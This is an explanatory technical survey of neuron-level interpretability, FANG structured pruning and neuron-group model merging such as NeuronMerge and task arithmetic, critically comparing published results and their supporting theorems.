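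An edit can change a model's answer without changing the neurons that produced the original one, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose neurons in layer 15 add 5 to the score of "Paris" on prompts for the capital of France. An edit to layer 8 could add 9 to the score of "Rome" on the same prompts. The model would now answer "Rome", although the neurons in layer 15 still add 5 to "Paris". An editing method that can write new weights can add a stronger signal at many layers, so its success is weak evidence of where the old signal came from. Erasing a fact by cancelling its effect on the answer is weak evidence for the same reason.

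The choice of neurons matters much more when the intervention can only strengthen or weaken what is already there. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, doubling or zeroing random neurons flipped at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 12.6% to 24.8% for QRNCA's neurons. This partly addresses Hase and colleagues' objection, because locating neurons helps one choose which activations to change, even if it doesn't help one choose a layer for new weights. It doesn't address Niu and colleagues' objection, because a multiple-choice answer can flip without changing what the model would say when asked the question the other way round.

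Chen and colleagues also found that they could predict answers from neurons much more reliably than they could change them. They pooled the neurons for each subject and used only the neurons' activity to predict the answers to new questions. The predictions were right for 96% of biology questions and 89% of geography questions, matching the model's own accuracy, and for 67% of chemistry questions, where the model scored 71%. But zeroing a question's own neurons flipped fewer than one answer in five. Other neurons presumably carry the same information, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall facts through several paths.

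This redundancy makes it very hard to remove knowledge from a model, because the model may still hold the knowledge after its answer changes. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it rather than remove it.

### Pruning by functional group

Pruning aims to remove the neurons a model needs least. Many methods score each neuron's importance using a small set of sample texts, the calibration set. They then delete the lowest-scoring neurons and adjust the remaining weights to compensate, without further training. If the sample contains little code, the neurons for code will barely fire and will get low scores. The pruned model may then still predict text like the sample well but have lost much of its ability to program.

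Yu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, try to prevent this with a method called FANG. Their calibration set is 128 passages of Wikipedia text with 2,048 tokens each. In every layer, they sort the tokens into seven clusters according to the vectors that enter the MLP, so a cluster contains tokens in similar contexts. Each neuron then gets a score for each cluster:

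score = average over the cluster's tokens of |activation × change in loss per unit of activation|

A neuron has a high score if small changes to its activation would affect the model's predictions on those tokens. The method assigns neurons to the seven clusters so that the groups are equally large and the scores are as high as possible overall. An eighth, shared group contains the neurons that rank near the top for the most clusters, and FANG never prunes it. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, each group has 1,376.

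FANG prunes the seven functional groups separately, so neurons for a rare kind of context compete only with one another. When it judges a group, it gives more weight to tokens from the group's own cluster and from similar ones. The weight falls with the distance between the clusters:

weight of a cluster = e^(−distance / *τ*) / (sum of the same quantity over all clusters)

For LLaMA2-7B, *τ* is 9. Three clusters at distances 0, 9 and 18 from the group's own would have weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the group's own tokens would count most but the others would still have some influence.

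The method also prunes some layers more heavily than others. It measures the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer, and prunes less where the similarity is low, because those layers change the stream more. Yu, An and colleagues call this measure "functional complexity", but it doesn't use the functional groups.

They combined FANG with two existing pruning methods, OBC and FLAP. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests of reading comprehension and common-sense or scientific reasoning. SoBP is a rival pruning method.

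| Model and share removed | OBC | OBC with FANG | FLAP | FLAP with FANG | SoBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 30% | 57.88 | 59.83 | 50.91 | 59.44 | 59.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 40% | 52.47 | 54.96 | 48.70 | 50.94 | 56.06 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 30% | 51.56 | 64.21 | 57.27 | 65.50 | 66.82 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 40% | 48.80 | 61.16 | 53.18 | 58.62 | 60.86 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 30% | 67.94 | 71.34 | 69.68 | 71.13 | 70.30 |
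| LLaMA2-70B, 40% | 67.23 | 68.77 | 67.96 | 69.30 | 68.58 |

FANG improves the method it is combined with by 1.3 to 12.7 points in every row, and it beats SoBP in four of the six rows. It also helps newer models. With 20% removed, Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.53 instead of 56.88.

Yu, An and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the grouping by adding the parts of the method to OBC one at a time, and by running the full method with neurons assigned to groups at random. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, which scores 66.69 before pruning.

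| Version | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| OBC alone | 57.88 | 52.47 |
| With uneven pruning across layers | 59.17 | 53.90 |
| With the shared group protected as well | 59.64 | 54.38 |
| Full FANG | 59.83 | 54.96 |
| Full FANG, but with random groups | 59.20 | 53.94 |

Uneven pruning across layers supplies well over half of the gain. With random groups, the full method scores almost exactly the same as uneven pruning alone, so dividing neurons into groups helps only if the groups follow their function. This is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, but they add only 0.6 points at 30% and 1.0 at 40%. Much of that comes from protecting the shared group, whose neurons have the least specialised functions. Pruning the specialised groups separately adds 0.2 and 0.6 points, so little that a different sample of Wikipedia might change the result.

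The groups probably account for even less of the largest gains in the main results. OBC did worse on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion-parameter one at both levels of pruning, which left a lot of room for improvement. When Yu, An and colleagues kept FANG's groups but replaced its rule for dividing the pruning among the layers, the larger model's score with 40% removed fell from 61.16 to 52.17. Most of the 12.4-point gain over OBC therefore depends on FANG's original rule.

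Changing the token weights helps check the idea that each neuron has one function. Giving all tokens equal weight lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Judging each group *only* on its own cluster lowered it by about 4 points, making the model worse than with OBC alone. Yu, An and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of tokens behind each judgement. The drop would also occur if neurons are useful outside the contexts they are grouped with, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

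FANG also can't fully correct a biased sample, because its clusters come from the same 128 passages as its importance scores. It can protect a function that is rare in the sample, but a function that never occurs there gets no cluster. An alternative is to choose better calibration texts. With 30% of the smaller model removed, OBC with uneven pruning, calibrated on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, scored 60.35, slightly above FANG's 59.83. FANG's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was much lower (7.23 against 10.24), but FANG had an advantage because the test text came from the same Wikipedia collection as its calibration set.

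### How accurate a group has to be

Suppose 200 neurons help a model recall a fact, and a group of 100 neurons includes 90 of them. The group is precise, since 90% of its members belong there, but it contains only 45% of the neurons that help.

This group could be good for steering. Its 90 correct neurons may be enough to change the answer, and pushing them harder can make up for the missing 110. The ten neurons that don't belong are a bigger problem, because pushing the group harder also magnifies their side effects. A few reliable neurons can also be enough for detection, where neurons that fire on other subjects cause false alarms. But detection depends on what activates a neuron, while steering depends on what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

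The same group is a poor choice for removing the fact, because the 110 neurons left out may still supply the answer, perhaps only when someone words the question differently. Completeness is also harder to check than precision. One can examine every member of a group, but finding the missing members requires searching the rest of the model. Precision also matters here, since the change is permanent.

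Pruning can use a less precise grouping than steering or editing can. It requires only a rough ranking of neurons, and mistakes matter mainly near the cutoff. A method that removes 30% of a layer will keep a vital neuron whether it ranks that neuron first or five-hundredth. People also don't need to be able to name the groups. FANG's seven clusters per layer have no descriptions, and a cluster that mixed dates with football scores would work as long as its neurons were useful on the same tokens. A grouping that improves pruning may therefore still be far too crude for editing a fact.

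## Merging fine-tuned models by neuron group

People often fine-tune the same base model several times, for instance once on mathematics and once on programming. Merging combines the weights of these specialist models into one model that should have all their skills, with no further training. However, the specialists' changes can conflict. Gu and colleagues designed their neuron labels for this problem and use them to decide which neurons to merge. Their method, NeuronMerge, raises scores slightly, though probably not for the reason they give in their theory.

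### Task vectors and task arithmetic

The usual way to merge comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base model's weights from a specialist's weights and call the result a task vector. To merge several specialists, they add a fraction of each task vector to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + *α*₁ × task vector 1 + *α*₂ × task vector 2 + …

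Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.52 in the math specialist and 0.49 in the coding specialist. Its entries in the two task vectors are 0.02 and −0.01. If both fractions are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.505. People usually choose the fractions by trying several values and testing the merged model.

This arithmetic works well. When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of image classifiers, the merged models kept 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy on average, and a merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it unchanged.

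### Why linearity helps

Merging usually adds only part of each task vector, so it helps if half of a task vector produces half of its effect. This property is called linearity:

output with *α* × task vector ≈ base output + *α* × (specialist's output − base output)

The effects of several task vectors should also add up. Suppose the math task vector raises the right answer's lead on a math question by 4, and the coding task vector lowers it by 3. With both fractions at 0.5, the lead rises by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in a linear model. Linearity makes the coding vector's effect on math questions predictable, but that effect can still be harmful.

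Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore distinguish linearity from weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task. They argue that task arithmetic requires only disentanglement. In their experiments with CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text, more linearity did not always produce a better merged model. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of one CLIP model raised the merged model's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.3%, but fine-tuning the model normally and making it linear afterwards lowered the accuracy to 65.0%. That last merged model kept more of its specialists' accuracy than the ordinary one did (85.2% against 80.0%), but the specialists had become much less accurate.

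### Merging each part of the model separately

The output of an ordinary fine-tuned language model does not change very linearly as its task vector is scaled. In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that single layers, attention parts and MLPs in their fine-tuned Llama-2 models were closer to linear than the whole models. Given the same input, each part's output changed almost linearly with the fraction of its task vector that was applied.

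They therefore choose separate fractions for each part. The aim is for the merged part to behave like the math specialist's on math texts and like the coding specialist's on code. Suppose an MLP's output is a single number. On math texts, math fine-tuning raises it by 2 and coding fine-tuning raises it by 1, while on code it is the other way round. The merged MLP should raise it by 2 on both, so

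2*α*₁ + *α*₂ = 2 and *α*₁ + 2*α*₂ = 2

and both fractions are 2/3. Real outputs have thousands of numbers, so no fractions satisfy every equation, and the method picks those with the smallest total squared error. Linearity makes this a matter of solving a small set of equations, for which 30 texts per task are enough.

Merging math, coding and translation specialists this way gave an average score of 51.05 on Llama-2-13B, compared with 48.24 for task arithmetic. On Llama-2-7B the scores were 42.88 and 39.59. But when Dai and colleagues divided the attention parts further, into separate heads, the averages fell to 22.59 and 8.16. They suspect that fine-tuning gives the same head different roles in different specialists, so one merged head can't reproduce them all. They suggest taking each head's function into account, which is roughly what Gu and colleagues do for neurons.

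NeuronMerge also uses DARE, a method from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). DARE sets a random share *p* of a task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*. If ten weights each add 0.1 to an output and *p* is 0.9, about one survives and adds 1.0, so the expected total stays the same. DARE can remove 90% or more of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning with little loss, so two task vectors overlap at fewer weights. It stops working after continued pretraining, when typical changes to a weight grow from under 0.002 to around 0.03.

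### NeuronMerge's rule

NeuronMerge starts by labelling every MLP neuron in the base model by the kind of text that activates it most strongly. The specialists keep the same labels, because light fine-tuning hardly changes them. When only two specialists are involved, the neurons for the third task count as general. The merge then has three parts:

1. For general neurons, it adds a fraction of each specialist's changes to the base weights. It computes these fractions separately in each layer, with Dai and colleagues' method.
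2. For math, code and translation neurons, it discards the changes from every specialist, so these neurons keep their base weights.
3. For the attention layers and embeddings, it uses either DARE or Dai and colleagues' method. This choice gives the two variants of NeuronMerge.

Unexpectedly, NeuronMerge's second step leaves the math neurons as they were before fine-tuning on mathematics, instead of taking them from the math specialist.

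### The theorem

Gu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the sources of non-linearity in an MLP layer. For simplicity, they use an older type of neuron, with one input vector and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is on if its input product, the pre-activation, is positive.

Let *a* be a neuron's pre-activation in the base model and *b* the change from fine-tuning. Let *v* be its output vector and *d* the change in that vector. If the neuron stays on, a fraction *α* of the task vector changes its output by

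(*a* + *αb*)(*v* + *αd*) − *av* = *α*(*ad* + *bv*) + *α*²*bd*

A neuron that stays off adds nothing before or after. If no neuron switches on or off, adding up the neurons that are on gives the change in the layer's output:

change = (*C*₁ + *C*₃)*α* + *C*₂*α*²

where *C*₁ is the sum of *ad*, *C*₃ the sum of *bv* and *C*₂ the sum of *bd*. The first term is linear. The second is not, but it multiplies two small changes together and is usually tiny.

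If a neuron's pre-activation of 2 rises by 0.2 and its output weight of 1 rises by 0.1, its output changes by 0.4*α* + 0.02*α*². If another neuron's pre-activation of 0.1 falls by 0.2 and its output weight stays at 1, it switches off when *α* reaches 0.5. The table compares the actual changes with those of a linear neuron that ends at the same point.

| *α* | Stays on | Linear | Switches off | Linear |
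|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.105 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.311 | 0.315 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At *α* = 0.5, the first neuron's output differs from the linear prediction by only 0.005. The second has already lost its entire output, a drop twice as large as predicted. Neurons that switch on or off are therefore the main source of non-linearity.

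Gu and colleagues reason that a neuron whose pre-activation is far above zero on all math texts won't switch off after a small update, so a group of such neurons should respond linearly on math. They conclude that grouping neurons by function makes merging work better.

In a gated neuron, fine-tuning changes three vectors instead of two, so a small *α*³ term also appears. SiLU bends gradually where ReLU has a sharp corner. Neither difference matters much when the updates are this small.

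### How much NeuronMerge improves the merged model

The main experiments merge specialists that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. The tests are GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HumanEval (Python problems) and translation between Chinese and English. Each table entry is the average over the tasks in the merge. The column "Specialists" gives the average when each specialist does only its own task, and "By part" is Dai and colleagues' method. The names in brackets show how each NeuronMerge variant merges the attention layers.

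| Merge | Specialists | Task arithmetic | DARE | NeuronMerge (DARE) | By part | NeuronMerge (by part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math + code | 71.48 | 69.73 | 69.84 | 71.12 | 69.18 | 70.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math + translation | 81.43 | 81.71 | 82.31 | 82.62 | 82.19 | 82.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code + translation | 77.02 | 74.81 | 75.11 | 75.44 | 74.77 | 74.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all three | 76.64 | 75.36 | 76.10 | 76.82 | 75.42 | 76.21 |
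| Llama-3.1-8B, math + code | 47.71 | 47.41 | 46.81 | 47.24 | 47.13 | 47.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math + translation | 71.55 | 70.45 | 70.27 | 70.39 | 70.43 | 70.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code + translation | 62.25 | 61.93 | 61.96 | 62.89 | 62.65 | 63.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all three | 60.50 | 59.04 | 58.26 | 59.94 | 59.37 | 59.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, math + code | 72.39 | 74.40 | 74.39 | 75.32 | 74.59 | 75.37 |
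| Llama-2-13B, math + code | 34.02 | 34.60 | 32.97 | 35.00 | 35.11 | 35.15 |

Each variant scores higher than the method it builds on in all ten rows, by 0.04 to 2.03 points. That consistency is the best evidence for NeuronMerge, although the rows share specialists and tests and so aren't independent. The results are less consistent against task arithmetic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the DARE variant scores lower than task arithmetic on math + code (47.24 against 47.41) and on math + translation. On math + code, it scores 2.1 points higher in coding but 2.4 lower in math.

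The headline gain on Qwen2.5-7B is also smaller than reported. Task arithmetic's scores of 78.77 in math and 61.59 in coding average 70.18, not the 69.73 in the table. This correction reduces the second variant's lead from 1.07 points to 0.62. The second variant scores 78.80 in math and 62.80 in coding, so it leads by less than one of the 1,319 math problems and two of HumanEval's 164 coding problems. Gu and colleagues ran NeuronMerge five times with different text samples, and the averages varied little, but the test problems were the same each time.

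The comparison with random groups is more convincing. The researchers assigned neurons at random to groups of the same sizes and again discarded the changes to the "math" and "code" groups. The average fell to 68.36, below that of every other method on that merge. Whether discarding changes improves the merged model therefore depends on which neurons are chosen.

### Choosing, merging or dropping

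Gu and colleagues also tried other ways of handling the task neurons while merging the general neurons as before. "Choose" copies a group from the matching specialist. "Merge" combines the specialists' changes, using separate fractions for that group. "Drop" returns the group to its base weights. The table gives the average of the math and coding scores for each combination.

| Math neurons | Code neurons | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
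|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Choose | 70.42 | 44.71 |
| Choose | Merge | 69.95 | 45.17 |
| Choose | Drop | 69.94 | 46.66 |
| Merge | Choose | 70.21 | 44.01 |
| Merge | Merge | 69.89 | 44.40 |
| Merge | Drop | 70.63 | 45.64 |
| Drop | Choose | 70.52 | 44.00 |
| Drop | Merge | 70.64 | 45.45 |
| Drop | Drop | 70.80 | 47.73 |

Dropping both groups gives the best result on both models. On Qwen, all nine results are within a point of one another, so the ranking there means little. On Llama, dropping both groups beats copying them from the specialists by three points.

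The row that merges both groups tests the theory most directly. If grouping by function makes a layer more linear, computing separate fractions for each group should work better than using the same fractions for the whole MLP. Separate fractions score higher on Qwen (69.89 against 69.18) but much lower on Llama (44.40 against 47.13), so dividing the neurons by function doesn't reliably improve a merge that keeps all of their changes.

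Another experiment separates the benefit of dropping the changes to the task neurons from the benefit of Dai and colleagues' fractions. Plain DARE scored 69.84 on Qwen2.5-7B. When Gu and colleagues used DARE for the attention layers and general neurons but dropped the changes to the task neurons, the score rose to 71.54. This was higher than either main variant, even though the general neurons' fractions didn't come from the linear equations. Across seven combinations of merging methods for the attention layers and general neurons, the scores ranged from 70.62 to 71.54. Most of the gain seems to come from dropping the changes to the task neurons.

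### Whether the theorem supports the rule

The theorem is correct, but the method doesn't follow from it. The theorem supports merging neurons that stay on throughout a task's data. If math neurons do this on math texts, their changes should be the safest to merge there, yet NeuronMerge discards them. It keeps the changes to general neurons, which the theorem gives no reason to expect to be linear.

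Grouping also can't make any neuron more linear. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, and whether a neuron switches off depends on its weights and the text, not on its label. Labels can help only by letting the merge treat some neurons differently from others. A neuron that stays off is also perfectly linear, since its output never changes. According to the theorem, a code neuron that never fires on math text is therefore as harmless there as a math neuron that always fires.

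The labels also don't identify neurons that fire throughout a task's data. A neuron can get the label "math" because four of the ten texts that activate it most strongly are mathematical, even if it fires on only one token in each. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running language models on small devices, split each dataset into sets of ten prompts and identified the most active 40% of neurons for each set. Between sets from the same dataset, these neurons overlapped by only 59% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Many neurons that are very active on some of a task's prompts are therefore less active on others.

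A different theorem points even more clearly towards the opposite rule. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume that the model responds linearly to small weight changes, and prove that task vectors then don't interfere if each task depends on its own features. A feature here is roughly what a single neuron computes. If the answers to coding problems don't depend on a certain math neuron, changing that neuron can't affect the model's coding, so merging the math specialist's version should be safe. Interference arises in features that both tasks use. On this account, the general neurons, which NeuronMerge merges, are the risky ones to merge.

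The two results could be compatible if the labels don't separate the tasks as the second theorem requires. The theorem's features affect a task's output, while the labels record only which texts activate a neuron. Han and colleagues also found that different kinds of formal reasoning, including arithmetic and code, share many influential neurons. So a "math" neuron may also matter for programming, and the two specialists may have changed it in conflicting ways.

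### Spurious forgetting, or a freezing mask

Gu and colleagues offer another explanation for why dropping works best, based on *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which trains a model on one task after another. The model's score on the first task can collapse even though it retains the knowledge, because later training disturbs how it applies that knowledge. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during later training prevents much of the damage. Gu and colleagues compare fixing these layers with NeuronMerge, which keeps the task neurons fixed, and suggest that merging the general neurons is enough to align how the specialists apply their knowledge.

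The comparison is loose because the earlier work fixes whole layers during training, while NeuronMerge resets selected neurons in every layer after training. One test of the explanation, which Gu and colleagues didn't run, would be to take a merged model that has lost some math ability and train it briefly on a few examples. If the knowledge is still there, its math score should recover quickly.

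A simpler explanation is that the labels act as a freezing mask. The base model can already do mathematics and write code, and the light fine-tuning adds little to either skill. The changes to the neurons most active on math may therefore do more harm than good when merged with the changes from another specialist. Leaving those neurons unchanged protects skills the base model already has.

Several results fit this reading. On Qwen2.5-7B, the math specialist scores 75.89 on GSM8K, and merging it with the coding specialist by task arithmetic raises the score to 78.77. On Qwen2.5-14B, the math specialist scores 77.71 and every merge scores above 83. Applying only part of the math fine-tuning apparently works better than applying all of it, unless the coding specialist's changes also help with math. The fine-tuning was also much gentler than Dai and colleagues', with a tenth of the learning rate.

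Gu and colleagues don't report the base model's score on GSM8K. If it was about 79, NeuronMerge would mainly be preserving an existing ability. They also don't report the score for a merge that drops every MLP change and combines only the attention layers. If that merge did equally well, the labels would be unnecessary. The random groups are some evidence that it would do worse, since dropping the changes to the wrong neurons lowered the score.

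### NeuronMerge on specialists with new skills

If the labels work as a freezing mask, NeuronMerge should do badly when the specialists can do things that the base model can't. *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case. It merges three versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to act as agents, which use software tools to complete tasks over many steps, and compares its own method with others, including NeuronMerge. The table shows the results for two of the six tests, online shopping and office work, and the average of all six.

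| Model | Shopping | Office work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
| NeuronMerge | 32.7 | 2.9 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.8 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| Plain averaging | 63.8 | 49.8 | 41.8 |
| ARM | 62.9 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| Best specialist on each test | 64.8 | 37.5 | 44.2 |

NeuronMerge scores within four points of the base model on all six tests. It seems to have preserved the base model so well that the merged model gained almost nothing from the specialists.

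This is one comparison, by researchers with a competing method, and the scores depend heavily on the settings. Plain averaging of three specialists is task arithmetic with every fraction set to 1/3, yet the two rows differ by 12.5 points. Different fractions might have helped NeuronMerge too, but the result is what one would expect from a method that discards the specialists' changes to the neurons most active on their tasks.

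Heavier training creates a different problem. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Alibaba built both from the same base model, with far more training than Gu and colleagues' specialists had. The two models score 84.4 and 81.8 on GSM8K, but merging them by task arithmetic produced a model that scored 22.0.

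Lee and colleagues can often predict such a collapse from the weights alone. For each weight, they measure how much the specialists' changes disagree:

interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change

If one specialist raises a weight by 3 units and the other lowers it by 1, the interference is (9 + 1)/2 − 1² = 4. If both raise it by 3, the interference is 0. A single score for the merge combines this measure with the size of the fractions. Among 22 merges, a threshold on this score flagged five of the seven that fell far below the base model and none of the other 15.

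Their repair averages the task vectors and then sets small changes to zero, with a higher cutoff in layers where the specialists disagree more. They apply it only to the MLP layers and leave attention at its base values. They call it PRISM, but it is unrelated to the neuron-description method of the same name. The repaired merge scored 81.4 on GSM8K but 30.2 on a harder math test, where the math specialist scored 53.6. Staying close to the base model prevented the collapse but lost much of what the math specialist had learned.

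This comparison didn't include NeuronMerge. The method would probably need changes for such models, because it relies on the base model's labels still describing the specialists. The weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B differ so much from the base model's that someone would have to check the labels first.

### Other ways to merge by neuron

Several later methods follow the opposite rule and keep the changes to a task's own neurons. The clearest example is Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*. They run each specialist on unlabelled texts or images from its task and score every neuron:

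score = average of |activation| × length of the output vector

One approach scores each neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream. For each fine-tuned model, it keeps the changes to the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and resets the other neurons to their base weights. It treats attention heads in a similar way, then combines the models with an ordinary merging method.

Suppose a neuron is highly active on math but not on code. Li and colleagues would add the math-tuned model's change to that neuron and discard the code-tuned model's, while NeuronMerge would discard both. Selecting changes by task makes sense if the model uses different neurons for different tasks. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the most active 20% of neurons for coding, mathematics, safety and instruction-following hardly overlapped.

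On 20 image-classification tasks, this step improved all eight merging methods they tested. It raised task arithmetic from 65.02% to 69.99% on the more accurate of two models, but added only 0.61 points to the best-performing method. In image classification, the specialists are usually much more accurate than the base model. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, for example, fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of one CLIP model from 48.3% to 90.2%. Discarding the changes to the most active neurons would probably lose much of that gain. Gu and colleagues' specialists were lightly trained, and copying the task neurons from the matching specialist, which is close to Li and colleagues' rule, did worse than discarding the changes to those neurons. The better rule may therefore depend on how much fine-tuning improved the specialists.

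Feng and colleagues also take task neurons from the specialists, but they try to preserve performance on the other tasks. They first build several merged models with standard methods and pick the one whose most active neurons best match those of the specialists. If this model is still weak on some task, they copy that specialist's most active neurons into it, except for neurons that are also among the most active on another task. They measure activity only on important parts of the text, such as commands to a tool. Their method had the highest average in the table above, though part of its advantage over plain averaging may come from the choice of starting model.

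*MIN-Merging* (2025) likewise selects each specialist's most important neurons for the merge. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) addresses the loss of language ability in language models trained to handle images. It suppresses the changes to the neurons, then restores them in a selected share of neurons. With nearly all changes suppressed, the model's visual ability was low. Restoring a moderate share recovered much of it without losing as much language ability. Here too, leaving neurons at their base values protects old skills but weakens new ones.

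*To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroMerging, a method with a confusingly similar name. It splits the change in each neuron's weights into a part parallel to the original weights and a part perpendicular to them, but it doesn't sort the neurons. If the original weights are (1, 0) and the change is (0.1, 0.2), the parallel part is (0.1, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 0.2). The parallel part makes the neuron more or less sensitive to what it already detected, while the perpendicular part makes it respond to something new.

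The method merges the parallel part of each neuron's weight change separately from the rest. On seven language tasks with the model T5-Large, it scored 82.2 on average, compared with 81.0 for the best alternative and 74.6 for task arithmetic, with extra data available for tuning every method's settings. Removing the parallel part hardly affects a fine-tuned model, while removing the other part does serious damage. This result is less informative than it sounds, because a neuron in this model has about a thousand input weights and the parallel part covers only one direction among those thousand, so it would usually be a very small share of the change anyway.
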